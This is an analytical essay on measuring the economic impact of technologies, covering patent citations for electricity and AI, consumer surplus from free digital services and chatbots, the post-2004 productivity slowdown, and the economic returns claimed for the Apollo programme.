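Moser and Nicholas (2004), in *Was electricity a general purpose technology?*, applied similar measures to electricity, the standard example. They examined citations to 1920s patents owned by publicly traded companies in patents from 1976 to 2002. In a passage quoted by Bekar and colleagues, Moser and Nicholas report that electricity patents had lower generality scores than others, fewer citations each and shorter citation lags. Chemical patents did better. Electrical inventions were unusually original, in that they rarely cited earlier patents. Moser and Nicholas nevertheless concluded that electricity did not meet the usual definitions of a general-purpose technology.

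Bekar and colleagues reply that most inventions that need electricity do not cite it. An inventor who patents a new vacuum cleaner or radio cites earlier vacuum cleaners or radios, not the generator, because patent law does not require a citation for the power source. The more common a technology becomes, the less likely inventors are to mention it. Many chemical inventions in the data also relied on electricity. Sorting patents into fields can mislead too. One of the most general inventions on Moser and Nicholas's list was an electric contact, notable for the chemical discovery that a silver-copper alloy resists heat and sparks, but Bekar and colleagues count it as part of electricity.

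They also point out that many of the changes made in redesigning factories around separate motors were never patented. This is a serious gap, because the patent data miss much of what was probably electricity's largest contribution to manufacturing. The data also leave out computers and communications, two of electricity's most important applications.

The dates are also a problem, because a patent from the 1920s could score well only if inventors still cited it half a century later. If an improved radio valve led to dozens of inventions in the 1930s but was obsolete by 1960, its patent would score poorly. The short citation lags that Moser and Nicholas found suggest that electrical patents went out of date faster than others.

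Bekar and colleagues are less convincing when they dismiss the test because no formal theory of general-purpose technologies makes predictions about patents. That may be true of the formal models, but in the same year Trajtenberg expected such technologies to have widely cited patents with long lags. Electricity did poorly on the signs he and Hall were looking for.

Citations are missing for chemicals too, since the designer of a plastic toy does not cite the inventor of the plastic. The ranking would reverse only if more citations were missing for electricity than for chemicals. That is probably the case, because so many unrelated products need power, but Bekar and colleagues do not measure the difference. The chemical patents may also have ranked higher because of how the patent office divides chemistry, although Hall and Trajtenberg got a similar result for chemicals with the international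 classification.

It still holds that inventors in the late twentieth century cited these companies' electrical patents from the 1920s less, and in a narrower range of fields, than their chemical ones. This is a surprising result about electrical engineering, and anyone who assumes that a general-purpose technology must rank highest on patent measures has to explain it. But it is weak evidence about electricity as a source of power, because the data leave out most uses of that power.

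*In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (Kander, Enflo and Schön, 2007) argues that measuring productivity effects requires methods other than patent analysis. It tests whether electrification and energy productivity (output per unit of energy) moved together over the long run in Swedish industry, and finds a clear effect in the broad branches that used electricity for several purposes. This supports electricity's economic importance but does not rebut Moser and Nicholas's argument about later inventions.

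### Breakthroughs identified from the text of patents

Citations are especially unreliable for older inventions, because the US patent office began to record them consistently only in 1947. Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent of 1876 received its first recorded citation in 1956 and had 10 by 2018. A 2002 patent for a way of swinging on a swing, issued to a five-year-old, had 11, several of them in patents about proteins that bind to DNA. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) gives these examples to explain why it instead measures importance from the wording of patents, using more than nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010.

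In their method, a breakthrough differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. They identify breakthroughs in four steps:

1. **They weight the words.** A term counts for more if the patent uses it often and few earlier patents used it. Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", so the phrase gets a high weight there.
2. **They compare pairs of patents.** Two patents that use the same terms in the same proportions have a similarity of 1, and two with no terms in common have a similarity of 0. The weights come from the date of the earlier patent, so Tesla's phrase still counts heavily in a comparison with a patent from 1898.
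3. **They calculate importance.** This is the patent's total similarity to patents filed in the next ten years, divided by its total similarity to those filed in the previous five.
4. **They select breakthroughs.** They subtract the average score for patents issued in the same year, because language and the quality of scanned text change over time. The top 10 percent of all patents are the breakthroughs, which they count each year relative to the American population.

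The division in the third step separates pioneering patents from those that followed. Suppose two patents each have a total similarity of 600 to later patents, but the first has a total similarity of 200 to earlier patents and the second has 600. The first scores 3 and the second scores 1. Kelly and colleagues contrast Tesla's patent with a 1990 General Motors patent for an alternating-current ignition system, which resembled later patents but also many earlier ones.

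To check the measure, they compiled about 250 historically important patents from published lists. On average, these ranked above 74 percent of all patents by the measure and 54 percent by citations. Most of this advantage comes from comparisons between periods. After adjustment for the year of issue, the figures were 78 and 75 percent. The measure also ranks some important patents far too low, placing pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth.

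The yearly counts show three waves of breakthroughs: 1870–80, 1920–35 and from 1985 onward. Electricity and transport were the leading fields in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications after 1980. Electricity was therefore prominent in the 1920s, the decade from which Moser and Nicholas drew their sample of patents. The two results are compatible if electrical patents strongly influenced invention over the next ten years but not after 1976. However, Kelly and colleagues do not measure generality, and a patent can score highly by resembling later patents in its own field.

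The first wave came about forty years before the surge in American factory productivity, and the second coincided with it. Kelly and colleagues find that a one-standard-deviation rise in their index tends to precede productivity growth 0.5 to 2 percent a year higher over the next decade. But three waves in 170 years are too few to show how long a new one should take to raise productivity.

The latest wave is also the hardest to interpret. Patents per person were roughly flat from 1870 to 1930, so more patenting cannot explain the first two waves. They rose steeply after 1980, which would have increased the number of breakthroughs even if the share of outstanding patents had not changed. A rush to patent in one field, such as software, can also make its early patents look influential because so many similar ones follow.

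### Patents and job advertisements on AI

Citation measures are slow because a patent needs about a decade to collect enough citations. *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2022) uses job advertisements as an earlier sign. Firms have to hire people with the right skills before they can do much with a new technology, and their advertisements show who wants to use it as well as who is inventing it.

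They used advertisements from more than 40,000 online job boards between 2010 and 2019 and compared 21 technologies, including blockchain, 3D printing, robotics and quantum computing. For each one they measured:

- how evenly the jobs that mentioned it were spread across industries
- how many of those jobs were in research
- what proportion of those jobs were in research
- how evenly the research jobs were spread across industries

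Machine learning and related skills, such as data science and natural language processing, ranked at or near the top on all of these. The rankings agreed well with measures from patents and helped predict later changes in the patent measures.

Goldfarb and colleagues conclude only that machine learning is relatively likely to be a general-purpose technology. They have no agreed threshold and no list of confirmed cases to check the method against. Some technology has to come first in any ranking, and all 21 candidates came from lists of much-hyped technologies by the consultancy Gartner. Employers may also ask for a fashionable skill before they know how to use it. Still, the test does distinguish between candidates, since machine learning did better than blockchain and 3D printing, which some researchers had also called general-purpose.

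More recent patent studies also find that AI is broad. *Technological impact, generality, and complementarity of artificial intelligence patents* (Lee and Jung, 2026) compared Samsung Electronics' AI patents from 1982 to 2018 with similar non-AI patents from the same company. The AI patents had more impact and wider generality, and fitted more closely with other technologies. Because both groups came from one firm, differences in how companies use patents cannot explain the result. But Samsung is an electronics company, so the result may not apply to farming or insurance. The data also end before generative AI became widespread.

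Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025), in *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, conclude that generative AI appears to be widely applicable, to keep improving and to prompt other inventions. Their patent data for 2000–2023 cover more than twenty areas of application, but very unevenly, with 32,780 patents in software, 5,994 in life and medical sciences, and 1,420 in banking and finance, according to PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology*.

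The newest counts come from *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026), by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. They are counts of patent families, each of which groups the filings for one invention. About 14,000 families for generative AI appeared in 2023, 18,862 in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025. The leading owners now include the Chinese electricity company State Grid and the German manufacturer Bosch. *AI patent surge signals broader global and industrial reach* (Scherer, 2026) presents this spread beyond software companies as a sign that AI is becoming a general-purpose technology.

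The spread of these patents is better evidence of generality than their total number. SoftBank alone published nearly 3,000 patent families in 2025, about 16 percent of that year's increase. About 9 percent of the 2025 families had appeared in more than one jurisdiction, down from about 14 percent in 2023. Applicants usually pay for foreign filings when they think an invention has commercial value, so the number of valuable inventions has probably grown more slowly than the total. Part of the fall may be temporary, because applicants often file abroad later, which would raise the 2025 share. Patent offices typically publish applications about 18 months after filing, so the 2025 figures mostly reflect work from 2024 or earlier.

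### Breadth and economic size

Patents and job advertisements can show within a few years whether firms outside a technology's original industry are inventing with it and hiring for it. Recent figures show that generative AI patents have not stayed almost entirely within software companies, which weakens one reason to doubt that the technology is general-purpose.

Patent citations are a much weaker guide to the size of a technology's economic effect than to how general it is. The generality index uses only the share of citations that comes from each patent class, so 40 citations spread evenly over four classes give almost the same score as 40,000 spread the same way. The cotton gin, which had one purpose and a large effect on productivity, would probably score much lower than a minor component that engineers use in many fields.

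Measures of a patent's importance are only loosely related to its value in money. Kelly and colleagues compared their importance scores with estimates, based on share price movements, of what each patent was worth to its owner. Among patents of the same type, firm and year, those in the top tenth for importance were estimated to be worth only 0.23 to 0.47 percent more than those in the middle. The value to society could vary much more, because share prices miss the benefits to everyone else, but patent records do not include those benefits either.

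State Grid, an electricity company, had 1,144 generative AI patent families by the end of 2025, which shows that it is trying to invent with the technology. To estimate the economic effect, researchers would need to know which of these inventions the company uses and how much they reduce the cost of supplying power.

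## Benefits that GDP leaves out

Like share prices, GDP misses much of what an invention is worth to the people who use it. If a technology gives people something for free, or makes a familiar product much better at the same price, they can gain more than GDP records. Economists have tried to measure such gains for lighting, the internet and, most recently, AI chatbots.

### How GDP misses a benefit

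A search engine costs its users nothing, so statisticians do not count it as household consumption. They treat the advertising that funds it as a cost of making whatever the advertiser sells, like the flour in a loaf of bread. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, discuss a proposal to count free, advertising-funded media as consumption, valued at what they cost to produce. This would raise American GDP by only about 0.5 percent, but a service can be worth far more to its users than it costs to produce.

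New products cause a different problem. Statisticians calculate real GDP by using price indexes to remove inflation. They added mobile phones and video recorders to the American consumer price index about a decade after they appeared, when their prices had fallen by about 80 percent. The index missed this fall, so it overstated inflation and made real output seem to grow more slowly than it did.

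GDP can also leave out improvements in quality. If a new lamp costs as much as the old one but gives twice as much light, the price of light has halved, yet an index that follows the price of lamps shows no change. Statisticians adjust some prices for quality, including computer prices, but the adjustments are incomplete.

### Consumer surplus

Consumer surplus is the difference between what users would pay for something and what they do pay. Someone who would pay $100 for a pair of shoes but gets them for $70 has a surplus of $30. When a service is free, its whole value to users is surplus. If a million people use a free service and each would have to be paid $500 a year to give it up, they gain $500 million a year that GDP does not record.

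The $500 is each user's willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which they would give up something they already have. Willingness to pay, the most they would spend to get it, is usually lower. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) note in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* that the gap can be very large for free digital services, partly because people are not used to paying for them. Income also limits how much people can pay, but not how much they can ask for.

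### The price of light

In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), the economist William Nordhaus measured the error in price indexes for lighting over two centuries. He chose lighting because lamps have changed completely but still provide the same service, illumination. He estimated how efficiently each kind of lighting produced light and used this to calculate the price of light itself, going back to ancient Babylon. He then compared the result with a conventional index of lighting prices.

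Nordhaus found that the conventional index had overstated the growth in the price of light since about 1800 by a factor of between 900 and 1,600, or 3.5 to 4 percent a year over roughly 190 years. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work about three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth century, they had to work less than half a second, according to Nordhaus's figures as quoted in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026).

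An error this large in one price has only a small effect on the national figures. If households spend 1 percent of their budget on lighting, an error of 4 percent a year in its price understates growth in their total consumption by 0.04 percentage points a year. Lighting is also unusual because it has improved enormously and scientists can measure its output exactly, while there is no similar unit for a haircut or a lesson. The period begins about eighty years before electric light went on sale, so electricity explains only part of the fall in price.

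### Valuing the internet by time spent

People pay little for the internet but spend a lot of time on it. In 2006 the economists Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow estimated the internet's value from the amount of time people spent on it. Even if a website is free, someone who uses it for an hour gives up an hour of earning money or doing something else. By relating time spent online to the value of people's time, Goolsbee and Klenow could estimate demand for the internet much as economists estimate demand for goods with a price.

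In data for 2005, the internet's share of people's time was 30 times its share of their spending. One estimate put the consumer surplus from the internet at up to 3 percent of full income, which is money income plus the value of leisure time. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, gives this as about $3,000 a year for the median person.

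Estimates of benefit based on time spent depend heavily on the value assigned to an hour. Economists often use the hourly wage, but someone who could not have worked during that hour may value it much less. Time spent can also be a poor measure of benefit, because a better search engine lets people finish sooner.

### Paying people to give up Facebook

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers offered each person in a representative sample of American Facebook users a single amount, between $1 and $1,000, to stay off Facebook for a month. The researchers told the users that they would pick one in every 200 participants at random and carry out that person's choice, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. If someone they picked had accepted the offer, they would pay after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook.

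People got different offers, so the researchers could work out how many would give up Facebook at each price. In 2016 the median price was $48.49, meaning that half of users would have accepted that amount or less. In 2017 it was $37.76, but the margins of error were wide enough that the fall could be due to chance.

A laboratory experiment with European students found much bigger differences between services. The median student needed €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month, €97 for Facebook and €59 for digital maps, but only €2.17 for Snapchat and nothing for Twitter. The students said they relied on WhatsApp to coordinate with family, friends and classmates.

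The largest survey collected about 65,000 answers from American internet users about giving up a whole category of services for a year, but this time no money changed hands.

| Category | Median value in 2017 (dollars per year) | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 17,530 | 13,947–22,080 |
| Email | 8,414 | 6,886–10,218 |
| Maps | 3,648 | 2,687–5,051 |
| Video | 1,173 | 940–1,490 |
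| Online shopping | 842 | 700–1,020 |
| Social media | 322 | 240–432 |
| Music | 168 | 129–217 |
| Messaging | 155 | 114–210 |

These medians add up to about $32,000, or roughly three-quarters of the average American's after-tax income in 2015. It is hard to believe that people were that much better off. Some probably needed search and email for their jobs, so they may have been thinking of their salaries when they answered.

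Brynjolfsson and colleagues also ran a check that casts doubt on the dollar amounts. They asked people to pick the best and worst options from lists that mixed losing various goods with earning less money. People ranked losing all search engines for a year as worse than earning $500 less but not as bad as earning $1,000 less. They ranked losing the whole internet as not as bad as earning $5,000 less. According to the paper, this method gives results closer to willingness to pay.

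The two methods rank the services in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.91, but their valuations of search engines differ by a factor of more than 17. Such surveys are therefore much better at ranking services than at valuing them. The researchers recommend looking at changes from year to year, because a constant bias largely cancels out. This is sensible, but detecting most changes would take larger samples than theirs.

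### The value of AI chatbots

The first estimate of the consumer surplus from generative AI was $97 billion in the United States in 2024. The four leading companies earned only about $7 billion there from their generative AI products that year, according to an article by Collis and Brynjolfsson quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, describe two later surveys of American users. Each person said whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for one randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500. In March 2026 the average value was $124.50 a month, and about 115 million adults under 65 were using the tools, so:

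$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion a year

The same calculation gave $116 billion for July 2025. In *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen updates the figure to $183 billion for July 2026. Growth in the last four months came entirely from new users, while the average value per user fell slightly.

A minority of users account for most of this $172 billion total. The median value in March 2026 was about $11 a month, up from about $3 the previous July. If every user had the median value, the surplus would be about $16 billion. Twelve percent of users refused even $500. The calculation treats $500 as their limit, so it may understate how much they value AI.

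The typical user therefore valued all AI chatbots combined in 2026 less than the typical Facebook user had valued Facebook alone ten years earlier. The comparison is rough because the AI survey was hypothetical, while the Facebook experiment used real payments. The result is still consistent with the evidence that many people have tried AI but few use it intensively.

Nearly half of the respondents used AI for work. If it helps them produce more for their employers, GDP already includes some of the value they report, and adding the whole surplus would count that part twice. The surplus grew by $67 billion in the year to July 2026, about 0.2 percent of GDP, which would be a useful addition to a year's growth, but only if the dollar values are right.

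### Whether the 2004 slowdown was real

American labour productivity grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 but by 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2015. Smartphones, social networks and online video spread during the slower period, so some economists suspected that the statistics were not capturing all of the growth.

Syverson calculated how much output the statistics would have to be missing. If productivity had kept growing at its earlier rate, GDP in 2015 would have been $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 for every American. The published version of 2017 puts the total at $3 trillion or more. People already enjoyed a large consumer surplus in 2004, so only an increase since then could explain the gap. Syverson looked for one in four ways:

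1. **Other countries.** Productivity growth slowed in 29 of the 30 countries with suitable data. If digital products were the cause of the error, the slowdown should have looked worst where people used or made the most of them. Its size had no clear relationship with either.
2. **Estimates of surplus.** Studies based on demand for broadband imply a surplus of $17 billion to $132 billion in 2015. Goolsbee and Klenow's method, with generous assumptions about the value of leisure, implies an increase of $842 billion since 2004. That is less than a third of the gap.
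3. **Digital industries.** The output of the industries that produce computers, software, media and telecommunications grew by 64 percent after inflation between 2004 and 2015. To fill the gap, it would have had to grow almost fivefold.
4. **Incomes.** If firms were paying staff to make things they gave away, measured national income should exceed measured output. It did, but the difference first appeared in 1998, before the slowdown, and came from unusually high profits, not wages.

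Much of the value that people placed on search engines and email in the later survey was not new, because Americans were already using both in 2004. The survey's figure for search alone, which is far more than $8,400, is therefore weaker evidence against the second result than it seems. Facebook was new, and the median user valued it at $48 a month, or less than $600 a year.

Byrne and colleagues reached the same conclusion by examining the official figures. They found many errors, but no sign that the errors had become worse overall. If statisticians miss one percentage point of growth every year, measured growth is too low both before and after the slowdown began, but the size of the slowdown is unaffected. Correcting the errors made the slowdown in labour productivity slightly larger. This was because official figures had long understated the fall in computer prices, which mattered more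 before 2004, when the United States made more of its own computers.

They also argue that most of the benefit of free services does not belong in productivity figures. When a parent buys a football and plays with the children, GDP includes the ball but not the game. Watching videos online is similar, because people combine an internet connection they pay for with their own free time. Even if statisticians included such benefits, one estimate suggests that they would add only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in business output, compared with a slowdown of about 1.75 points.

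This is a convincing answer to the claim that the slowdown was an illusion. But it doesn't show that free services are unimportant, and Byrne and colleagues accept that market productivity may have become a less reliable guide to people's welfare.

### Older inventions were undercounted too

The economist Robert Gordon argues that statistics also missed much of the value of earlier inventions. *The end of economic growth* (Gordon, 2016) describes how electric light and household machines freed Americans from darkness and drudgery in the century after the Civil War. According to a Bureau of Labor Statistics review of his work, running water and sewers greatly reduced infant mortality, a benefit that GDP does not measure. The review also notes that price indexes have historically been slow to reflect new inventions.

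Anyone who adds the unmeasured value of search engines to recent growth should also add the unmeasured value of clean water and electric light to earlier growth. Otherwise the comparison favours the newer technology. Nordhaus's results suggest that the correction for light alone could be large.

Gordon asks audiences to imagine choosing between everything invented before 2002, including running water and indoor toilets, and everything invented since, but without running water or toilets. Audiences laugh because the answer is so obvious, according to the Bush Center's *Gordon's Challenge to Growth Believers*. The people in the 2019 ranking exercise would probably also choose the toilets, since they rated losing theirs for a year as worse than earning $20,000 less.

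The writer Kevin Kelly disagrees, citing on his blog, The Technium, poor households in the Chinese province of Yunnan that have phones but no toilets. However, a phone is much cheaper than plumbing, so these households may have bought what they could afford. Gordon's choice is not quite fair either, because it compares about ten years of inventions with one of the most valuable inventions ever.

### Why a large surplus does not show transformation

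Water and salt both have a large consumer surplus. People would pay almost anything for drinking water if they had none, but it costs them very little. A household spends a few dollars a year on salt but would pay many times that rather than go without. Both were as necessary a thousand years ago as they are now, so their surplus is not evidence that they have changed the modern economy.

A surplus also measures what people would lose if a product disappeared today. As in Edgerton's example of computers, this loss can be much larger than what they gained from the product, because they may since have given up the alternatives. For example, someone imagining a year without search engines would no longer have printed directories to use instead.

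Surveys of users can also miss transformative technologies. Few households would ask for money to give up the electric motors in a distant factory, because they have never seen the motors. They still benefit through cheaper goods and higher wages, and GDP includes much of that benefit.

The economist Diane Coyle, writing for the Bennett School of Public Policy in December 2026, argues that growth depends on which human needs a technology meets rather than on what it can do. Most studies of AI are about how much it will raise productivity, and few are about what the extra output will be for. Coyle compares AI with printing. Scribes in fifteenth-century Europe produced perhaps 50,000 manuscripts a year, and within 50 years of Gutenberg's first press, printers were producing millions of books. Printing now makes up 0.5 percent of British GDP and electricity generation about 2 percent, though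 a monk in 1450 might have expected printing to become the main source of growth.

Coyle concludes that these technologies are fundamental to the economy but no longer drive its growth, because growth comes from unsolved problems. She similarly expects AI's share of the economy to shrink as AI becomes cheap. That is plausible in the long run, but a lower price does not always reduce spending. If the price of an AI task falls by 90 percent and people buy twenty times as many, they spend twice as much. AI's share could grow for years if people keep finding new uses for it.

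Her argument also affects where economists should look for benefits. A survey of chatbot users should capture much of the gain if AI mostly helps people write emails. But if AI helps researchers discover a drug, the survey may miss many of the patients who benefit, because they may never have used a chatbot. GDP will include the price of the drug but not the patients' extra years of life.

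## The Apollo programme: a large project and its wider effects

GDP also excludes some of the benefits claimed for Apollo, such as national prestige. But NASA's contractors and supporters have claimed very large economic returns too, and economists have checked some of these claims.

### Cost and size

*A Higher-Fidelity Cost Analysis of Project Apollo* (Dreier, 2020) gives NASA's official total for the programme as $25.4 billion. Working from NASA's yearly budget documents, Dreier calculates a total of $25.8 billion, or $298.2 billion in 2024 dollars. The whole lunar effort, including the robotic probes and the Gemini flights that prepared for the landings, cost $28.0 billion, or $326.0 billion in 2024 dollars.

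*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) reports that NASA's share of federal spending rose from about 0.9 percent in 1961 to 4.4 percent in 1966. At its peak, NASA received more than 0.7 percent of GDP. In 1965 it employed 34,300 people and its contractors employed another 376,700. These figures cover all of NASA, not only Apollo.

Apollo landed people on the Moon about five months before Kennedy's deadline, but a country can do that without becoming more productive.

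### The studies of the 1970s

In 1971 the Midwest Research Institute, a contract research organisation, estimated that the $29 billion NASA had spent between 1959 and 1969 would return $207 billion by 1987, or about $7 for every dollar. According to Hertzfeld's *Measuring the Economic Impact of Federal Research and Development Investment*, the institute started with American total factor productivity growth, subtracted estimates for education, economies of scale and a few other causes, and credited the rest to research and development (R&D). It then assumed that NASA's R&D was as productive as other R&D.

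That assumption determines the answer in advance. If NASA had accounted for a fifth of the country's R&D spending, this method would have attributed a fifth of the gains to it even if nobody outside the space programme had ever used its work.

A few years later Evans (1976), of the forecasting firm Chase Econometrics, tried to measure NASA's effect separately. He estimated a return of $14 for every dollar, based on the statistical relationship between NASA's R&D spending and national productivity growth. Using a model of the whole economy, he projected that an extra $1 billion a year for NASA from 1975 would raise yearly GNP by $23 billion by 1984.

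The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the study in *NASA Report May Overstate the Economic Benefits of Research and Development Spending* (1977). It accepted the study as useful exploratory research but concluded that it did not convincingly prove such large benefits. According to Hertzfeld, the GAO found that the results were very unstable. Chase had tried about 60 versions of its equation on only 15 years of data and kept the one that seemed best. NASA's R&D was also only about 0.25 percent of GNP, which is less than the margin of error in the GNP figure. In 1980 Chase repeated the work with longer and corrected data, and the effect was no longer statistically different from zero.

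The Bureau of Labor Statistics did no better with separate equations for 52 industries. NASA's R&D seemed to raise productivity in 3 industries, lower it in 33 and make no clear difference in 16. The space programme is unlikely to have harmed 33 industries. The bureau blamed the short period studied, which began at a peak in the business cycle and ended in a trough. These failures suggest that national statistics were too crude to show whether NASA had an effect.

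Hertzfeld himself is sure that NASA's research raised productivity in the long run, because case studies describe many useful inventions. But case studies can overstate the benefits too. In 1977 the consultancy Mathtech examined nine of the more successful technologies NASA had passed on to private firms. Its ratios of benefits to costs ranged from 3:1 for research on how trains behave on tracks to 340:1 for zinc-rich coatings. The costs included only the work of adapting and transferring each technology, not the original research. This is the right comparison for deciding whether NASA should help firms use its existing research, but it cannot show whether Apollo was worth its cost, especially as Mathtech left out the failures.

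### Who bought the first chips

The best-known economic claim for Apollo is that it launched the integrated circuit, or chip, which combines several transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. The spacecraft needed a small, light guidance computer, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) decided to build it from chips when these were new and expensive.

According to Laws (2019), in *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon*, the engineer Jack Kilby built an early chip at Texas Instruments, which announced it in March 1959. Fairchild Semiconductor began selling its first commercial chip in March 1961, two months before Kennedy's speech. Early in 1962 the MIT engineers ordered 100 chips at $43.50 each to test, and NASA then approved a computer based on them. In 1963 the project used 60 percent of all chips made in the United States.

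NASA ordered a large number of chips for Apollo and insisted on rigorous tests and on inspecting its suppliers' factories. Fairchild struggled to make enough chips until it adopted a process that engineers had recently developed for transistors, which increased the number of working chips from each batch more than 25 times. Laws also thinks Apollo's order gave the new technology credibility with other buyers.

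Apollo did not remain the largest buyer of chips for long. In 1962 Texas Instruments won a contract to design 22 chips for the guidance system of the Minuteman II nuclear missile. By 1965 Minuteman had overtaken Apollo, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. Commercial orders soon exceeded Apollo's too. The first generation of Apollo computers used nearly 200,000 chips and the second about 800,000, while the computer maker Burroughs alone planned to buy 20 million for one family of machines. By then the main chip manufacturers were short of capacity and less interested in Apollo, so a newcomer, Philco-Ford, made most of the chips that flew to the Moon.

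Without Apollo, then, chips would still have existed, and Minuteman would have supplied a large early market within two or three years. It is harder to say what would have happened without either programme. Second-hand figures reposted by Whitridge show that the US government bought every chip sold in 1962 and 72 percent of those sold in 1965. Few private customers would have paid 1962 prices, and NASA dates the first commercial product containing a chip, a hearing-aid amplifier, to 1964. But total sales in 1965 were 20 times those of 1962, so private buyers alone bought more than five times the 1962 total. Demand that grew this fast would probably have appeared without either programme, perhaps a few years later.

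*Quantifying the Benefits to the National Economy from Secondary Applications* (1976), a study for NASA by the consultancy Mathematica, assumes that others would eventually have developed the same technologies as NASA, so it credits NASA only with making them available sooner. If an invention is worth $1 billion a year and arrives two years early, the gain is about $2 billion, however many decades people go on using it.

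Mathematica asked experts outside NASA how much time the agency had saved on four technologies: chips, insulation for very cold liquids, gas turbines for power stations and a computer program for analysing structures. Its best estimate of the total benefit was about $7 billion, of which chips accounted for $5.08 billion. Mathematica had picked these four partly because it expected large benefits, and it warned against drawing conclusions about NASA's work as a whole.

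Seven billion dollars was more than twice NASA's yearly budget at the time, but it was small relative to the economy. Hertzfeld says the estimate covers the ten years from 1975, so the benefit from chips averaged about half a billion dollars a year, or 0.03 percent of American GNP, which was then about $1.7 trillion.

### NASA's contractors and their neighbours

Kantor and Whalley studied the effects of NASA's contracts on American manufacturing from 1947 to 1992. NASA looked for firms that were already good at what it needed, and such firms might have grown quickly without its money. Kantor and Whalley therefore needed a way to predict, independently of NASA's choices, who would get contracts.

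Kantor and Whalley used Soviet technology to identify American firms that were well placed to win NASA contracts later. Declassified CIA reports describe the technologies in the Soviet space programme, and Kantor and Whalley searched American patents from before 1958 for similar scientific terms. A county's electronics firms were well placed if their patents resembled Soviet space technology. Nobody could have chosen these firms for that reason in 1957, because NASA did not yet exist.

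About 89 percent of the contract money went to two industries, electronics and transportation equipment, which includes aircraft. Kantor and Whalley compared counties with high and low space capability in these two industries, then subtracted the same comparison for other industries:

estimated effect = (extra growth of high-capability counties in space industries) − (extra growth of high-capability counties in other industries)

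The subtraction removes any general advantage of the high-capability counties, such as better universities. The two kinds of county grew at much the same rate before 1958, which supports the comparison. The sample covers 86 urban counties and 19 industries.

The contracts clearly made the space industries bigger. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor said companies receiving the money grew by 35 to 50 percent relative to others. But they did not become noticeably more productive, and other industries in the same or neighbouring counties showed no sign of gains.

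Kantor and Whalley also estimated a fiscal multiplier, which is the increase in output for each extra dollar of government spending. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025), the published version of the study, reports a multiplier of about 0.3 and concludes that the economic effects were only modest. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, gives 0.6 to 0.8 as typical of government spending in general. The 2023 draft had a multiplier of 1.6, close to the estimates it cited for other spending. The fivefold change between versions is a good reason not to rely on the exact number, but neither estimate is evidence that NASA's research money raised output more than ordinary government spending does.

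A delay is an unlikely explanation, because Kantor and Whalley found that the effects were not much larger in the late 1980s and early 1990s than in the 1960s and 1970s.

The study is less conclusive about the whole country. Kantor and Whalley used a model of trade and migration to estimate the national effect, and found that it was about the same as the local one. They also compared whole industries across the country, and found that those that worked for NASA had grown larger but not more productive.

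However, if Apollo made chips cheaper for factories everywhere, high- and low-capability counties would both have benefited, and comparing them would not show the benefit. The study also leaves out services, foreign countries, and research at universities and NASA's own centres. It is therefore strong evidence against the idea that NASA contracts made a region's productivity grow faster, but weaker evidence against the claim about chips.

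Kantor's explanation is that Apollo combined existing ideas and sped up their development, without adding much new knowledge. This fits NASA's own estimate, reported by Hertzfeld, that about 9 percent of its spending went to basic research and 91 percent to development. Robert Fogel, who had questioned the importance of railways, doubted as early as 1966 that research for such a specific mission would produce much of commercial value.

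### A much larger estimate

Corrado, Grassi and Paolillo (2025), in *Technology Spillovers from the Final Frontier*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They traced citations from other patents to space patents, including indirect ones, where a patent cites another patent that cites a space patent. They used the results in a model of the American economy. They estimate that each dollar of space spending in the 1960s eventually raised output by $6.00, or $2.20 if future gains count for less than immediate ones.

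Their method can detect knowledge that spread across the whole country, which comparisons between counties miss. But it is a poor test of Apollo. Their "space sector" is an industry category that covers aerospace in general, including makers of ordinary aircraft. This category's share of patents peaked in the second quarter of 1960, a year before Kennedy proposed the landing. The estimated timing of the spillovers also depends on the version of the model. An earlier paper, *The macroeconomic spillovers from space activity* (Corrado, Grassi and colleagues, 2023), put their peak between the late 1960s and the early 1980s.

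The benefits of aerospace research in general are not necessarily benefits of going to the Moon. Those wider benefits may well have been large. Jet engines, for example, made air travel much faster.

### Prestige, photographs and management

The US government funded Apollo mainly for political reasons. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite in 1957, and Americans feared they were falling behind. Kantor believes the geopolitical benefits of the space race were real, and Whalley suggests judging the programme by how much people value completing the mission. Whalley's approach is fairer than judging Apollo by a productivity target it never had.

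Historians could test the claim about prestige with surveys of foreign opinion from the period. They would need to find out whether people's view of American power improved after July 1969, how long the improvement lasted, and whether any government changed its policy because of it. A change in policy is the hardest of these to show, but it matters most for a claim that Apollo transformed world politics, because admiration for the astronauts would not be enough to support that claim.

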